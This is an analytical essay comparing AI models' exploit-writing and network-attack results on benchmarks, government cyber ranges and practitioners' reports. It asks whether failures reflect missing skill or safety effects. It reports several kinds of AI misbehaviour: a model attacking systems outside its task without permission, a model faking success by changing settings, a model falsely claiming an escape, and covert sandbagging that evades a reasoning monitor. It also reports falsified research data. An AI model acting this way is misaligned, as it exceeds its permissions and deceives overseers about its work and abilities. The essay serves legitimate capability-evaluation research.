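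OpenAI's successes and Irregular's failures are compatible because the tests differed. OpenAI used a great deal of computing power on two targets, with web access, while Irregular tested a wide range of software and devices without public internet access. "Hardened" can also mean different things, and the browser test shows how easily a target can be less protected than normal without the testers noticing. A failure on one hardened target doesn't cast doubt on a success against another, but it suggests that the model can't reliably break into hardened systems.

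The remaining disagreement is about how many hardened systems Astra can defeat. OpenAI's first condition refers to "many", but its public account describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI is withholding the product names and configurations because the flaws may still be unpatched, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how well defended the targets were. The published evidence shows that Astra can defeat at least some production defences. The claim that it can do so in many systems rests largely on OpenAI's judgement, and Irregular's results are a reason for some doubt.

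### What the newer models' successes imply about the older ones

If a new model solves tasks that an older one did not, with much the same access, the older model probably lacked the skill. The other explanation is that the older model could have solved the tasks but refused, and the new model refused less often.

Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on ExploitBench with the same limits and with filters off, which makes them a good pair for testing this. Opus 5 reached code execution in 99 trials and Opus 4.8 in two. If the two models were equally skilled, that gap would mean Opus 4.8 made a serious attempt only about one-fiftieth as often. But with coaching, Opus 4.8 demonstrated an average of 5.56 of the 16 capabilities per trial, which is hard to do without trying.

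In 150 Firefox trials, Opus 4.8 gained register control and then went no further. A lack of skill is a much more likely explanation than last-minute refusals, although both fit the results, because the task asks for a complete exploit from the beginning and Opus 4.8 did finish 22 of them.

The results for Sol and Astra also suggest that refusals aren't what hold down scores on exploit benchmarks. Astra did better than Sol on these benchmarks even though it was more inclined to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

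This comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI explains that attackers wrote many of its test prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes Sol look more compliant than it would be on ordinary requests. Astra is also less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests. Astra might therefore refuse more real attacks than Sol but be more willing to do a benchmark task on an isolated machine.

Sol's own results are more convincing. It scored 78.5% on the older V8 bugs, so it can't have been refusing most requests to exploit V8. On the recent bugs it scored at most 11.5%, although the request was much the same. Some of the drop comes from stricter scoring, since the older test gives partial credit. Official Chrome releases may also look a little more like real targets, which could prompt some refusals. But a model that wrote exploits for dozens of older V8 bugs is unlikely to have refused nearly all of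 the 20 recent ones.

OpenAI also gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. With its safeguards off, Sol went after systems outside the task, without permission, in about half of the tests. Sol was clearly willing to attack, but it scored lower than Astra, which never went after outside systems.

Changes in the tests explain some of the gains. The developers have allowed more attempts and looser time limits than Lee and Brumley or Wang and colleagues did. But more attempts wouldn't have helped Opus 4.8 much. It succeeded in two of 410 trials, and at that rate five attempts would give it about a 2% chance on a typical bug. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested under the same conditions, so test conditions can't explain the gap between them.

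Anthropic tried to reduce cyber ability in Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.8 inherited any of that reduction, part of the jump to Opus 5 would come from undoing a safety measure rather than from ordinary progress. The change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview avoids this problem because Opus 4.6 came before the attempt.

Sources disagree about where the new skill came from. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a commentary from the week of the announcement, instead suggests that it came from explicit training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Either way, Mythos Preview has a skill that Opus 4.6 lacked. But explicit training would make the comparison slightly harder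 to interpret, because rewarding a model for working exploits also makes it more willing to attempt them. Anthropic also says it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. If that is right, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 probably owes little to training that made it more willing.

This reasoning does not yet apply to Astra's own failures, because no later model has solved the seven Elite challenges and there is no successor to compare it with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can deliberately underperform without detection when testers push it to. Its failures on hardened targets are therefore weaker evidence of missing skill than those of Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

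## Multi-stage attacks: simulated networks and practitioners' reports

A working exploit takes several linked steps inside one program, and in spring 2026 most public models failed partway through. An attack on a company's network links many more steps across many machines. A model might be able to complete each step separately and still fail to link them, because it loses track of what it has tried or builds on a mistake. That failure would also be due to a lack of skill, though in planning and persistence rather than in exploiting memory corruption, so removing refusals wouldn't fix it.

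The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. Two security companies, Hacktron and AISLE, have also published first-hand accounts of how far models get with and without human help.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network. The Decoder describes the network as four subnets with around 20 machines. The model starts with network access but no login credentials, and must take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery.

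The April 2026 results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Range | Date | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
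| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

The Decoder earlier reported two completions in 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI's figure of three is the better one to use because it is more recent and firsthand, although AISI doesn't explain the change. According to The Decoder, the newer version of Mythos Preview is the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

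Each version made only ten attempts, so the improvement from three completions to six could be luck. A model that finishes 45% of the time would finish three or fewer in about a quarter of sets of ten, and six or more about as often. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one never did, so some of the improvement is probably real.

AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and they were still making more progress with more tokens at that limit. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI doesn't say in either post whether the deployment filters were on.

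Still, refusals can't have stopped most attempts early. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. Since three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18 ((220 − 96) / 7). The earlier steps would already have given a model that refuses to attack networks plenty of reason to stop.

The best evidence that the models have trouble joining steps comes from AISI's single tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation in isolation. Six of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. Yet with up to 40 times as many tokens, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones only six times in ten, and GPT-5.5 only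 three times in ten. Their willingness to attack probably differed little between the two kinds of test.

This doesn't quite isolate the effect of joining steps together, because the ranges may contain individual steps that are harder than anything in the single tasks. In Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower, for example, AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

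A model's score on these ranges, high or low, is also weak evidence of how good it is at binary exploitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks in The Last Ones as reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, moving between machines, reverse engineering and establishing further access. Most of that work involves no memory corruption. An attacker who finds an administrator's password can log in without exploiting any compiled program, and a model that misses the password will fail however good it is at exploiting V8.

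### How small failure rates add up

If an attack has *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *r*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, a model would complete a 32-step attack 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 98%, it would complete the attack 52% of the time. The difference of three percentage points would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it almost triples the success rate of the whole attack.

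By the formula, a model that completes The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten succeeds at each step about 96% of the time, and one that completes it in six out of ten succeeds about 98% of the time. So a sudden jump from never finishing a range to often finishing it doesn't require a sudden jump in skill.

AISI's results indicate that real steps vary in difficulty. The newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower three times in ten, which works out at 84% per step over seven steps, compared with 98% per step on The Last Ones. If all steps were equally hard, the two rates would be the same. One or two hard steps in Cooling Tower probably caused most of the failures.

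Opus 4.6's results suggest the same thing, though less clearly. If each attempt ended at the first failed step, an average of 16 completed steps would imply about 95% reliability per step, and about two attempts in ten should have reached the end. None did, but that would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it's only weak evidence that Opus 4.6 kept meeting particular steps it couldn't do.

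Steps also affect one another. A password stolen early may open several machines later, and a wrong belief about the network can cause every later step to fail. All the steps share one token budget, so a model that wastes half of it on the first machine has less left for the rest.

The biggest departure from the formula is that models can retry. Suppose a model succeeds at each step only half the time. With one try per step, it would complete all 32 steps about once in four billion attempts. With five tries per step, its chance of passing each step rises to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), and its chance of completing the whole attack rises to 36%. Retrying helps only if the model notices that a try has failed and does something different next time. It also depends on the lack of defenders, since in a monitored network a failed try could end the attack.

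### Zero Energy

In AISI's later results, models had much less trouble with long attacks. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a range it had spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separate directories of accounts and machines, for the company's corporate, management and research sides. The model has to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research side. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the network, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route for the model to find.

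| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher. In May, the best rate on the easier range was six in ten.

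AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, but the press accounts don't report whether trained refusals remained. That hardly matters for the two Astra models, which succeeded, but some of Sol's failures here might be refusals. OpenAI found that Sol declined nearly all of a set of advanced cyber requests even with its filters off. The press accounts also don't report how far Sol got, which would help to settle the question. A lack of skill still seems more likely, given how readily Sol attacked outside systems in OpenAI's own simulations.

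The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones. AISI also observed the Astra models building or repairing their own tools, forming hypotheses, and designing experiments to test them, the sort of checking that makes retries useful.

The network was better defended than AISI's earlier ranges, though some important defences were missing. It had automated protection on each machine, but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. One of Windows's main protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without the break-in that should have come first. This presumably helped Sol as much as the Astra models, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it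 made the attack shorter than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

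Help Net Security writes that the models used protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating systems, but it doesn't mention memory corruption. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the newest models can sustain a long attack, but only indirect evidence about binary exploitation. Practitioners' published reports include a long piece of work that definitely was binary exploitation.

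### Hacktron's Chrome exploits

In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (15 April 2026), co-founder Mohan Pedhapati describes spending a week getting Claude to exploit an outdated version of Chrome. According to his table of costs, Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for all but about $2 of the $2,283 bill.

The model produced a working exploit that ran a program of Pedhapati's choice. This took 2.3 billion tokens over 1,765 requests and about 20 hours of his time. The target was nine major versions behind the current Chrome and ran without the browser's process sandbox, as in the chat application Discord, which bundles that version. The V8 heap sandbox was on.

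Pedhapati describes his help as "purely operational". He recognised when Claude was repeating itself, ended unproductive sessions and suggested more promising targets. He never used the debugger himself or taught the model how V8 works.

His account suggests that he contributed more than this. Claude tried 27 failed approaches before finding one that worked, and Pedhapati eventually chose the flaw for it because Claude hadn't identified the easiest option. He also picked the second flaw, an already disclosed way to escape the heap sandbox. When Claude got stuck on a problem he didn't understand either, he had to study it himself, find the mistake and give the model very specific directions.

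Claude still did a substantial part of the work. In about a day, it built a primitive inside the sandbox from the published patch, with no public exploit to copy. The public Claude models got roughly as far on ExploitBench. Opus 4.6 needed a person for choosing between flaws and getting out of the sandbox.

Most of the six problems Pedhapati lists at the end concern long tasks rather than any single technique. Claude guessed instead of checking, forgot what it had already tried, and rarely recovered once it was stuck. At one point it changed the application's settings so the program would open without any exploit. Refusal is not on the list, and a model that cheats to appear successful isn't avoiding the task.

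Three months later, Pedhapati repeated the exercise on a recent version of Chrome. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its Ultra setting, wrote a full exploit for the part of the browser that processes web pages. The work took three days and cost $1,596.89, with what he calls "limited nudges". His list of steps doesn't include an escape from the browser's process sandbox.

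He writes that most of the earlier problems were gone. Sol Ultra usually checked its assumptions before relying on them, and it abandoned bad ideas when the evidence contradicted them. It delegated about 70% of the work to 74 copies of itself, and kept track of its progress even though the software repeatedly cut the main copy's working memory by over 90%.

At the Medium setting, Sol got stuck outside the heap sandbox, returning to approaches that had already failed, and Pedhapati stopped it. The trained refusals were presumably much the same at Medium and Ultra. The settings differed in how much the model reasoned and how it organised the work, so Sol seems to have failed at Medium because it couldn't sustain a long task. Medium had used only about 430 million tokens when he stopped it, compared with 2.1 billion for Ultra, so more time might have helped, though he saw no progress.

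In a third Hacktron account, *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal describes using Claude to attack a live server belonging to PostHog, a software company that has since fixed the problem. Opus 4.6 finished an exploit that worked on his own test machine but stalled at the last stage against the real server, where a memory location was different. He switched to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic released it partway through his work, and it completed the attack after "plenty of back-and-forth". The comparison isn't equal, because Opus 4.8 started with everything Opus 4.6 had done. Still, Opus 4.6 stalled at adapting the exploit to a new environment, as one would expect of a model that is weak at carrying work from one stage to the next.

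Jaiswal then tried the same exploit with other models. Grok 4.5, from xAI, completed it without hints in about an hour and a half. Two open-weight models, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, escaped the heap sandbox but couldn't achieve code execution, even with hints. DeepSeek v4 pro didn't escape, although it claimed it had. Grok had stalled in Pedhapati's test on a newer version of Chrome, so results on a single target are weak evidence of a model's general ability.

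Hacktron sells AI-assisted code review, so it benefits from frightening accounts of unpatched software. By the time it published the GPT-5.6 account, it was also working with OpenAI to find flaws in OpenAI's systems. The exploits are hard to fake because Hacktron published the code. But we have only the company's word for how much help the models needed, and nobody counted the nudges in the second exercise. Hacktron also chose which successes to write up, so its accounts show what a model can do with a skilled supervisor but not how often it succeeds.

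### AISLE's tests of small models

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, appears at first to have found the opposite. Fort tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised with Mythos Preview, and writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models he tried, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a serious memory-corruption flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

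None of the models built a working exploit. Fort gave each model the faulty function, isolated from the surrounding code, and asked for an assessment. The models had no tools and ran no code, so they could describe an attack but not test one.

When Fort asked how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, the models gave sensible answers. But he had told them which defences were missing, a good part of what an attacker would need to work out. He then described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in its exploit. None of the small models found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed others that he considers plausible but didn't try.

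Recognising a flaw was also less impressive than it first appeared. After a reader raised the question, Fort showed the models the repaired function, in most cases three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b called it safe every time. Three others reported a flaw on all three runs, so their finding the real flaw is weak evidence of skill. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, gpt-oss-120b explained the whole problem, while Qwen3 32B called the code secure.

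Fort acknowledges most of these limits and suggests that the boundary may lie between reasoning about an exploit and inventing a new way to deliver one. His broader conclusion is that the surrounding system matters more than the model, which is also the argument for buying AISLE's product. The tests give that view some support for finding flaws, but they can't support it for exploitation because they involved no system around the model.

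Of the small models Fort tested, gpt-oss-120b was the best at explaining flaws. Yet in OpenAI's earlier tests, reported by Wallace and colleagues, it had failed on simulated networks without hints, and refusals were not the cause. For this model at least, being able to explain a published bug did not mean being able to carry out a long attack.

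## Failures that could be missing ability or a safety effect

A model can fail because of its safety training without openly refusing. It might wrongly call a bug unexploitable, leave out the harmful part of an answer, or hide what it can do. Its developer might also have trained the skill out of it. A count of open refusals, such as the 36 for GPT-5.4 in ExploitGym, includes none of these failures.

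### Giving up early

Wang and colleagues read the ExploitGym transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged the bug unexploitable and stopped well before the two-hour limit. The table compares these models' average effort on successful tasks with their average effort on all 898 tasks.

| Model | Successes | Minutes per success | Minutes per task | Calls per success | Calls per task |
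|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 22 | 14 | 102 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 18 | 67 | 102 | 286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 51 | 76 | 170 | 175 |

Of the seven models tested, only Opus 4.7 had an average run that was shorter than its average successful run. The other models worked longer on the tasks they failed than on the ones they solved. Opus 4.7's average run ended after 54 calls, about half as many as its successful runs took, so it probably gave up on some tasks before doing the work needed to solve them.

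Gemini is a much milder case. It gave up early relative to the time limit, but its average run had about as many calls as its successful runs.

Opus 4.7 may have misjudged the bugs. Recognizing that a small overflow is exploitable requires imagining several steps that nobody has built yet, and a model that can't see the next step may sincerely conclude that there isn't one. Sometimes that conclusion would be right, since many of the bugs are probably unexploitable. But Opus 4.7 also failed 232 of the 239 tasks that at least one model solved. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of those bugs it called unexploitable.

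The other possibility is that these verdicts were quiet refusals, because Opus 4.7 had learned to avoid exploit work.

The two Claude models differed most in how many flags they captured through a bug other than the one in the task. Opus 4.6 captured 21 this way, and Opus 4.7 captured two. Some models that gave up on the intended bug looked for another way in, but Opus 4.7 seems mostly to have stopped. It may have been reluctant, or it may have been following instructions, since the task was to exploit the bug provided.

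The difference in successes, 7 against 15, is weaker evidence. If 22 successes were divided at random between two equally good models, the split would be at least this uneven about 13% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 at the highest reasoning setting, "max", but Opus 4.7 one step lower, at "xhigh". They say they did this because Opus 4.7 often stopped early, so the lower setting seems to have been a response to the early stopping rather than its cause. The difference still makes the comparison uneven, and the lower setting may have reduced the number of times Opus 4.7 succeeded.

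A tester could distinguish missing ability from a safety effect by giving the model the same bugs in two runs. In the first, the model only rates how serious each bug is, which is routine work for a defender. In the second, it has to write the exploit. If it rates a bug as exploitable in the first run but unexploitable in the second, the failure is probably a safety effect. If it is wrong both times, it lacks the ability to judge exploitability. The kernelCTF bugs would suit this test because people have already written working exploits for them.

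A second test is to tell the model to continue, and ExploitBench comes fairly close to doing this. Opus 4.7 built primitives for 12 bugs there, with or without coaching messages that asked it to continue. On those bugs, at least, stopping too soon doesn't seem to have been its main problem.

### Ability reduced in training

Anthropic had also tried to make Opus 4.7 worse at cyber work. In its April 2026 release post, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company wrote that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber ability while leaving other abilities alone. The model also had separate deployment filters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic wanted to test these filters on a less capable model before releasing stronger ones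 more widely.

The post shows that Anthropic tried to reduce the model's cyber ability, but not that it succeeded. The results look like a partial success, since a successful reduction would produce a model that improves in general but not on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model scored 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi summarises the system card as showing cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

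Opus 4.7's weakness at writing exploits could also have arisen without a safety effect. Opus 4.6 programmed well but could hardly write an exploit, so exploit writing evidently doesn't improve in step with general ability. Opus 4.7 may likewise have improved at most things without reaching the level needed to write working exploits.

Results from the next model, Opus 4.8, don't show whether the failures came from missing ability or a safety effect. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests but still far behind Mythos Preview. A bigger improvement would have been likely if Anthropic had dropped a large and effective reduction, but it may have kept the reduction, or the reduction may never have had much effect. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 performed about the same, so a tester with ordinary access would have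 missed the improvement.

If a developer did succeed in reducing a model's ability, removing every refusal would not restore it. Suppose a model could have solved 15% of a set of tasks, but its developer lowered that to 1% and also trained it to refuse half of them. Removing the refusals would raise its score from 0.5% to 1% rather than 15%.

The inability would be real, but the low score would be a poor basis for forecasting the next model's performance. The score reflects one developer's choice about one model, so a successor trained without the reduction could improve sharply even if its general ability hardly changed.

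Some training may suppress a skill without removing it. If a developer penalises good exploit-writing answers, the model may learn to give bad ones while keeping most of the underlying knowledge. Such training could even explain Opus 4.7's quick verdicts. That explanation is uncertain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also declared many bugs unexploitable, and Google didn't announce any attempt to reduce the model's ability.

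Anthropic could measure the effect of the reduction by comparing Opus 4.7 with a version that went through the same training without it. It could then train Opus 4.7 on a small set of exploit tasks to find out whether the skill was gone or only suppressed. If the skill came back after a few examples, it had probably only been suppressed. If the model needed as much training as one that had never had the skill, the reduction had removed it. Similar training uncovered no hidden ability in gpt-oss, but nobody had announced a reduction for that model.

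### Incomplete answers

OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which help with a sensitive request only as far as the company considers safe. An answer like this may fail a test without containing a refusal, because it leaves out the detail the grader checks for.

OpenAI corrects for refusals in its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra by finding them with automated probes and counting them as correct answers. This gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, where OpenAI also counts safe completions as correct, Astra's score rises from 63% to 90%, which moves it above the expert threshold of 80%. On three other laboratory tests, the correction adds between 4 and 15 percentage points.

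The corrected score is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. But the 27-point difference shows how much safety training can lower a score, even on a test that a developer runs to measure ability.

OpenAI describes this correction for biology but not for its exploit tests, where it would work badly. An agent writing an exploit makes hundreds of calls and could hold back at any of them, whereas a multiple-choice question has only one answer for a probe to label. Counting every doubtful run as a success would also give an upper bound too high to be useful on tasks the model would usually fail anyway.

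A helpful-only model avoids these problems, and OpenAI has a helpful-only version of Astra. On two tests of biological prediction, the finished model scored 0.40 and 0.42, while the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and 0.45. Refusals and incomplete answers therefore did not lower the finished model's scores much on those two tests. OpenAI could use the same helpful-only model to run this comparison on ExploitGym.

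That comparison would still have a weakness, because training that penalises only open refusals may teach the helpful-only model to fail quietly instead. To check that the training worked, testers would need to confirm that the helpful-only model does well on other sensitive tasks that the finished model declines.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, for example if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. Most of the published evidence is about whether models can sandbag when testers tell them to. It is much less clear whether they do it unprompted.

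OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering test, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors, while Sol didn't underperform even when told to. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

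Astra did not try to conceal underperformance on the multiple-choice test when OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to avoid detection. So the results show that Astra can hide underperformance, but not that it tends to do so.

The same system card includes findings from AISI, an outside evaluator. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Without written reasoning, Astra can solve about half of competition maths problems that take a person 31 minutes, while Sol reaches the same rate only on problems that take about four minutes. AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra does so.

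Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for unprompted sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days to test, and it doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence in either direction.

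Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Mythos Preview by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts for signs such as refusals and deliberate mistakes. According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary of the review, 597 of the transcripts came from a helpful-only version working on biology. The other 403 came from the finished model working on other subjects, so any cyber transcripts came from a model that still had its trained refusals. This kind of review can also detect sandbagging only if it is visible in a transcript, and Astra's results suggest that a capable model may leave very few visible signs.

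Deliberate underperformance is an unlikely explanation for the weak exploit scores of spring 2026, at least for OpenAI's models. To hide it, a model has to control what it writes in its reasoning, and those models mostly couldn't. When reasoning at moderate length, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about the content of its reasoning 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. If GPT-5.5 had been underperforming deliberately, anyone who read its reasoning would probably have noticed.

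Outsiders, however, often can't read a model's reasoning. Companies tend to give them summaries instead, and AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An outside tester might therefore have to judge an unexplained failure from the model's actions alone, and a deliberate mistake can look the same as an accidental one.

Astra's own failures are harder to interpret. On OpenAI's selection of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it captured the intended flag only 1.3% of the time. In its reasoning, it often considered whether the task was impossible by design. A model that believes a task is impossible may try less hard without deliberately hiding its ability, so the failures could reflect a wrong guess that the tasks were impossible.

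There is also good reason to doubt that Astra was hiding its cyber ability in general. It got full marks on ExploitBench, and OpenAI gave it the company's highest cyber rating. A model trying to avoid restrictions would have performed much worse. Astra did fail all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, but those were meant to be the hardest, and their difficulty is enough to explain the failures. The failures would also fit a model that hid only its most alarming abilities.

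Further training would help show whether Astra lacks the ability. OpenAI could reward it for solving similar tasks and then test it again on new ones. Rapid improvement after a few successes would suggest that Astra had been performing below its ability, though some of the gain could be ordinary learning. Testers could also present the same challenges as routine engineering work, with no sign of a safety test. If Astra did much better on those, signs that it was being tested had probably affected its earlier scores.

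### Defensive work on binaries

Reverse engineering is the best example of a task that requires a close understanding of compiled software but gives a model little reason to refuse. Defenders use it to work out what suspicious files do when they don't have the source code, and it doesn't involve attacking anything. If a model does badly at it, the natural explanation is that it lacks the skill.

The BinaryAudit benchmark tests one part of this. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* describes how the company hid backdoors (secret ways to gain access) in compiled server software. The models had to find each backdoor and point to its location, using standard analysis tools. Three of the models were also tested on ExploitGym.

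| Model | BinaryAudit | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 6.0% |

Some of the strongest models of early 2026 failed about half or more of these tasks, even though any security team would welcome this work. GPT-5.2-Codex, from December 2025, scored 46% with no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported backdoors in 17% of the clean programs.

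Those scores depend on the reasoning setting. Quesma lists GPT-5.2-Codex at 46% with the "xhigh" reasoning level and 9% without it, and GPT-5.4 at 18% with it and 2% without. Weak elicitation can therefore account for part of a low score on binary work, even when refusals are unlikely.

The order of the models also reverses between the two tests. Opus 4.6 scored almost three times as high as GPT-5.4 on backdoors but wrote less than a third as many exploits. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had the skill to write exploits and was holding back, because recognising a backdoor already in the program doesn't require the ability to build an exploit that works against a running target.

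In August, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a harder test of reverse engineering. Its developers spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs. According to Columbia DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, they didn't use public programs because a model that has read a program's source code during training may recognise the program instead of analysing it. The developers compiled the programs into 262 versions, some with protections that scramble the code or encrypt the text inside it. A model fully solves a version only by completing all six of its tasks.

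Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) gives these results, updated in September. They show the share of versions that each model fully solved.

| Type of program | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 11% | 38% | 66% |
| File formats | 0% | 6% | 44% |
| Games | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| Firmware (six versions only) | 33% | 67% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 fully solved about 10 of the 262 versions, although it had written 120 exploits in ExploitGym. The two results are compatible because ExploitGym supplies the source code, and a model that is weak at reading binaries can still be fairly good at exploiting a program whose source it can read. The SRE-Bench results therefore can't explain low ExploitGym scores by themselves, but they show that these models lacked some low-level skills for reasons that had little to do with refusing.

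Vals AI compares protected versions of software with ordinary versions compiled in the same way. For network protocol software, Sol completed all the tasks on the four ordinary versions but only 48% of those on the protected ones. The protections scramble the code, which made the work harder without making a request to analyse a network protocol look any more dangerous.

Malware is a less reliable check, because a filter may react to malicious code even when the user is defending against it. Sol's score on the malware tasks fell from 67% to 8% when the developers added protections. Sol took at least 55 steps on every malware version where it scored zero, so filters didn't stop it at the start.

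The malware result for Opus 5 is more ambiguous. Opus 5 completed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5 on network protocols and file formats, but the two models tied on malware, each averaging 0.31 of the six tasks. Filters or trained refusals may have held Opus 5 back, or its advantage may not extend to malware. Vals AI could find out by rerunning the malware tasks with the filters off and counting how often the model declined.

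By September 2026, the weakness had almost disappeared in the strongest model. OpenAI reports that Astra fully solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. Sol's figure is more than twice its overall rate of about 31% in the Vals AI results. The extra attempts probably explain some of that difference, but different settings must have contributed too, because without them Sol would have needed to solve nearly everything outside the games category to reach 68.7%.

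Astra's gain on this defensive work most likely comes from greater skill, since there was little reluctance to overcome. It still failed more than half of the ExploitGym tasks. Some of those are probably impossible, but the others required building a working exploit, which no SRE-Bench task does.
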